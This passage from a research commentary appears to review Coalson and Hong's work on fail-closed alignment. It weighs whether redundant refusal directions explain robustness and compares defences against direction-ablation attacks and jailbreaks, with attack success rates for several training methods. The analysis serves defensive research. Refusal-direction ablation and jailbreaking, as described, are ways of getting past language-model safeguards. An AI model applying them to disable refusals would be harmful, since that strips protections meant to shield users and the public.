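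This is good evidence that the model has a backup, but not that it has ten. If the model still refuses after losing all ten directions, something outside them must be producing the refusals, which is what the last rounds of training rewarded. The ten directions might also back one another up, but the experiment can't show this because the outside mechanism could be producing all the refusals. Directions 6 to 10 were also barely active on harmful prompts, so removing them changed little. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may produce non-linear mechanisms that a search for directions doesn't find.

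The trained Llama 3 8B still depended somewhat on single directions. Ablating one direction found by a new gradient search raised attack success to 17%, compared with 93% for the original model and 1% when the ten training directions were ablated together.

### Redundancy or more training

Coalson and Hong attribute the robustness to the way refusal is arranged. The best support comes from Gemma 2 2B, where removing only the newest direction, instead of all earlier ones, gave an attack success rate about five times as high, with nearly the same compliance on harmless prompts. Both versions used the same data, so the data can't explain the gap. But the original model's rate on these four attacks was 54.8%, and a fivefold difference near 2% is only a few percentage points, so most of the improvement came without the redundancy.

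Part of that improvement may come from additional training. Attack success fell steadily over the first seven rounds, but each round added both a direction and another pass through the examples. Coalson and Hong don't report ten rounds on the same data with nothing removed, a comparison Yu and colleagues made for ReFAT. The amount of data seems to matter little, since a quarter of it per round still brought average attack success down to 2.2%, compared with 1.1% for the full set. The kind of data matters more, as training on another model's replies gave clearly worse robustness and more over-refusal than training on the model's own.

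If redundancy were the main cause of robustness, defences that leave a model dependent on one direction should leave it vulnerable to jailbreaks. Coalson and Hong's results for the four models in their first test allow a rough check of this prediction. The first column averages the effects of two separate ablations, one of the difference-in-means direction and one of a direction found by gradient search.

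| Training | Attack success after ablating one direction | Attack success of six jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 28.4% |
| Refusal training with harmful reply openings | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| DeepRefusal | 11.8% | 3.4% |
| LAT | 22.4% | 2.5% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 2.5% | 1.8% |

Fail-closed alignment does best on both measures, as the explanation predicts, but the LAT results don't fit the explanation. Ablating the difference-in-means direction still made the LAT versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B give harmful answers to more than half of the requests, so these models had no adequate backup for that direction. Yet jailbreaks succeeded against them only 2–3% of the time, perhaps because the training made the direction harder for a prompt to suppress.
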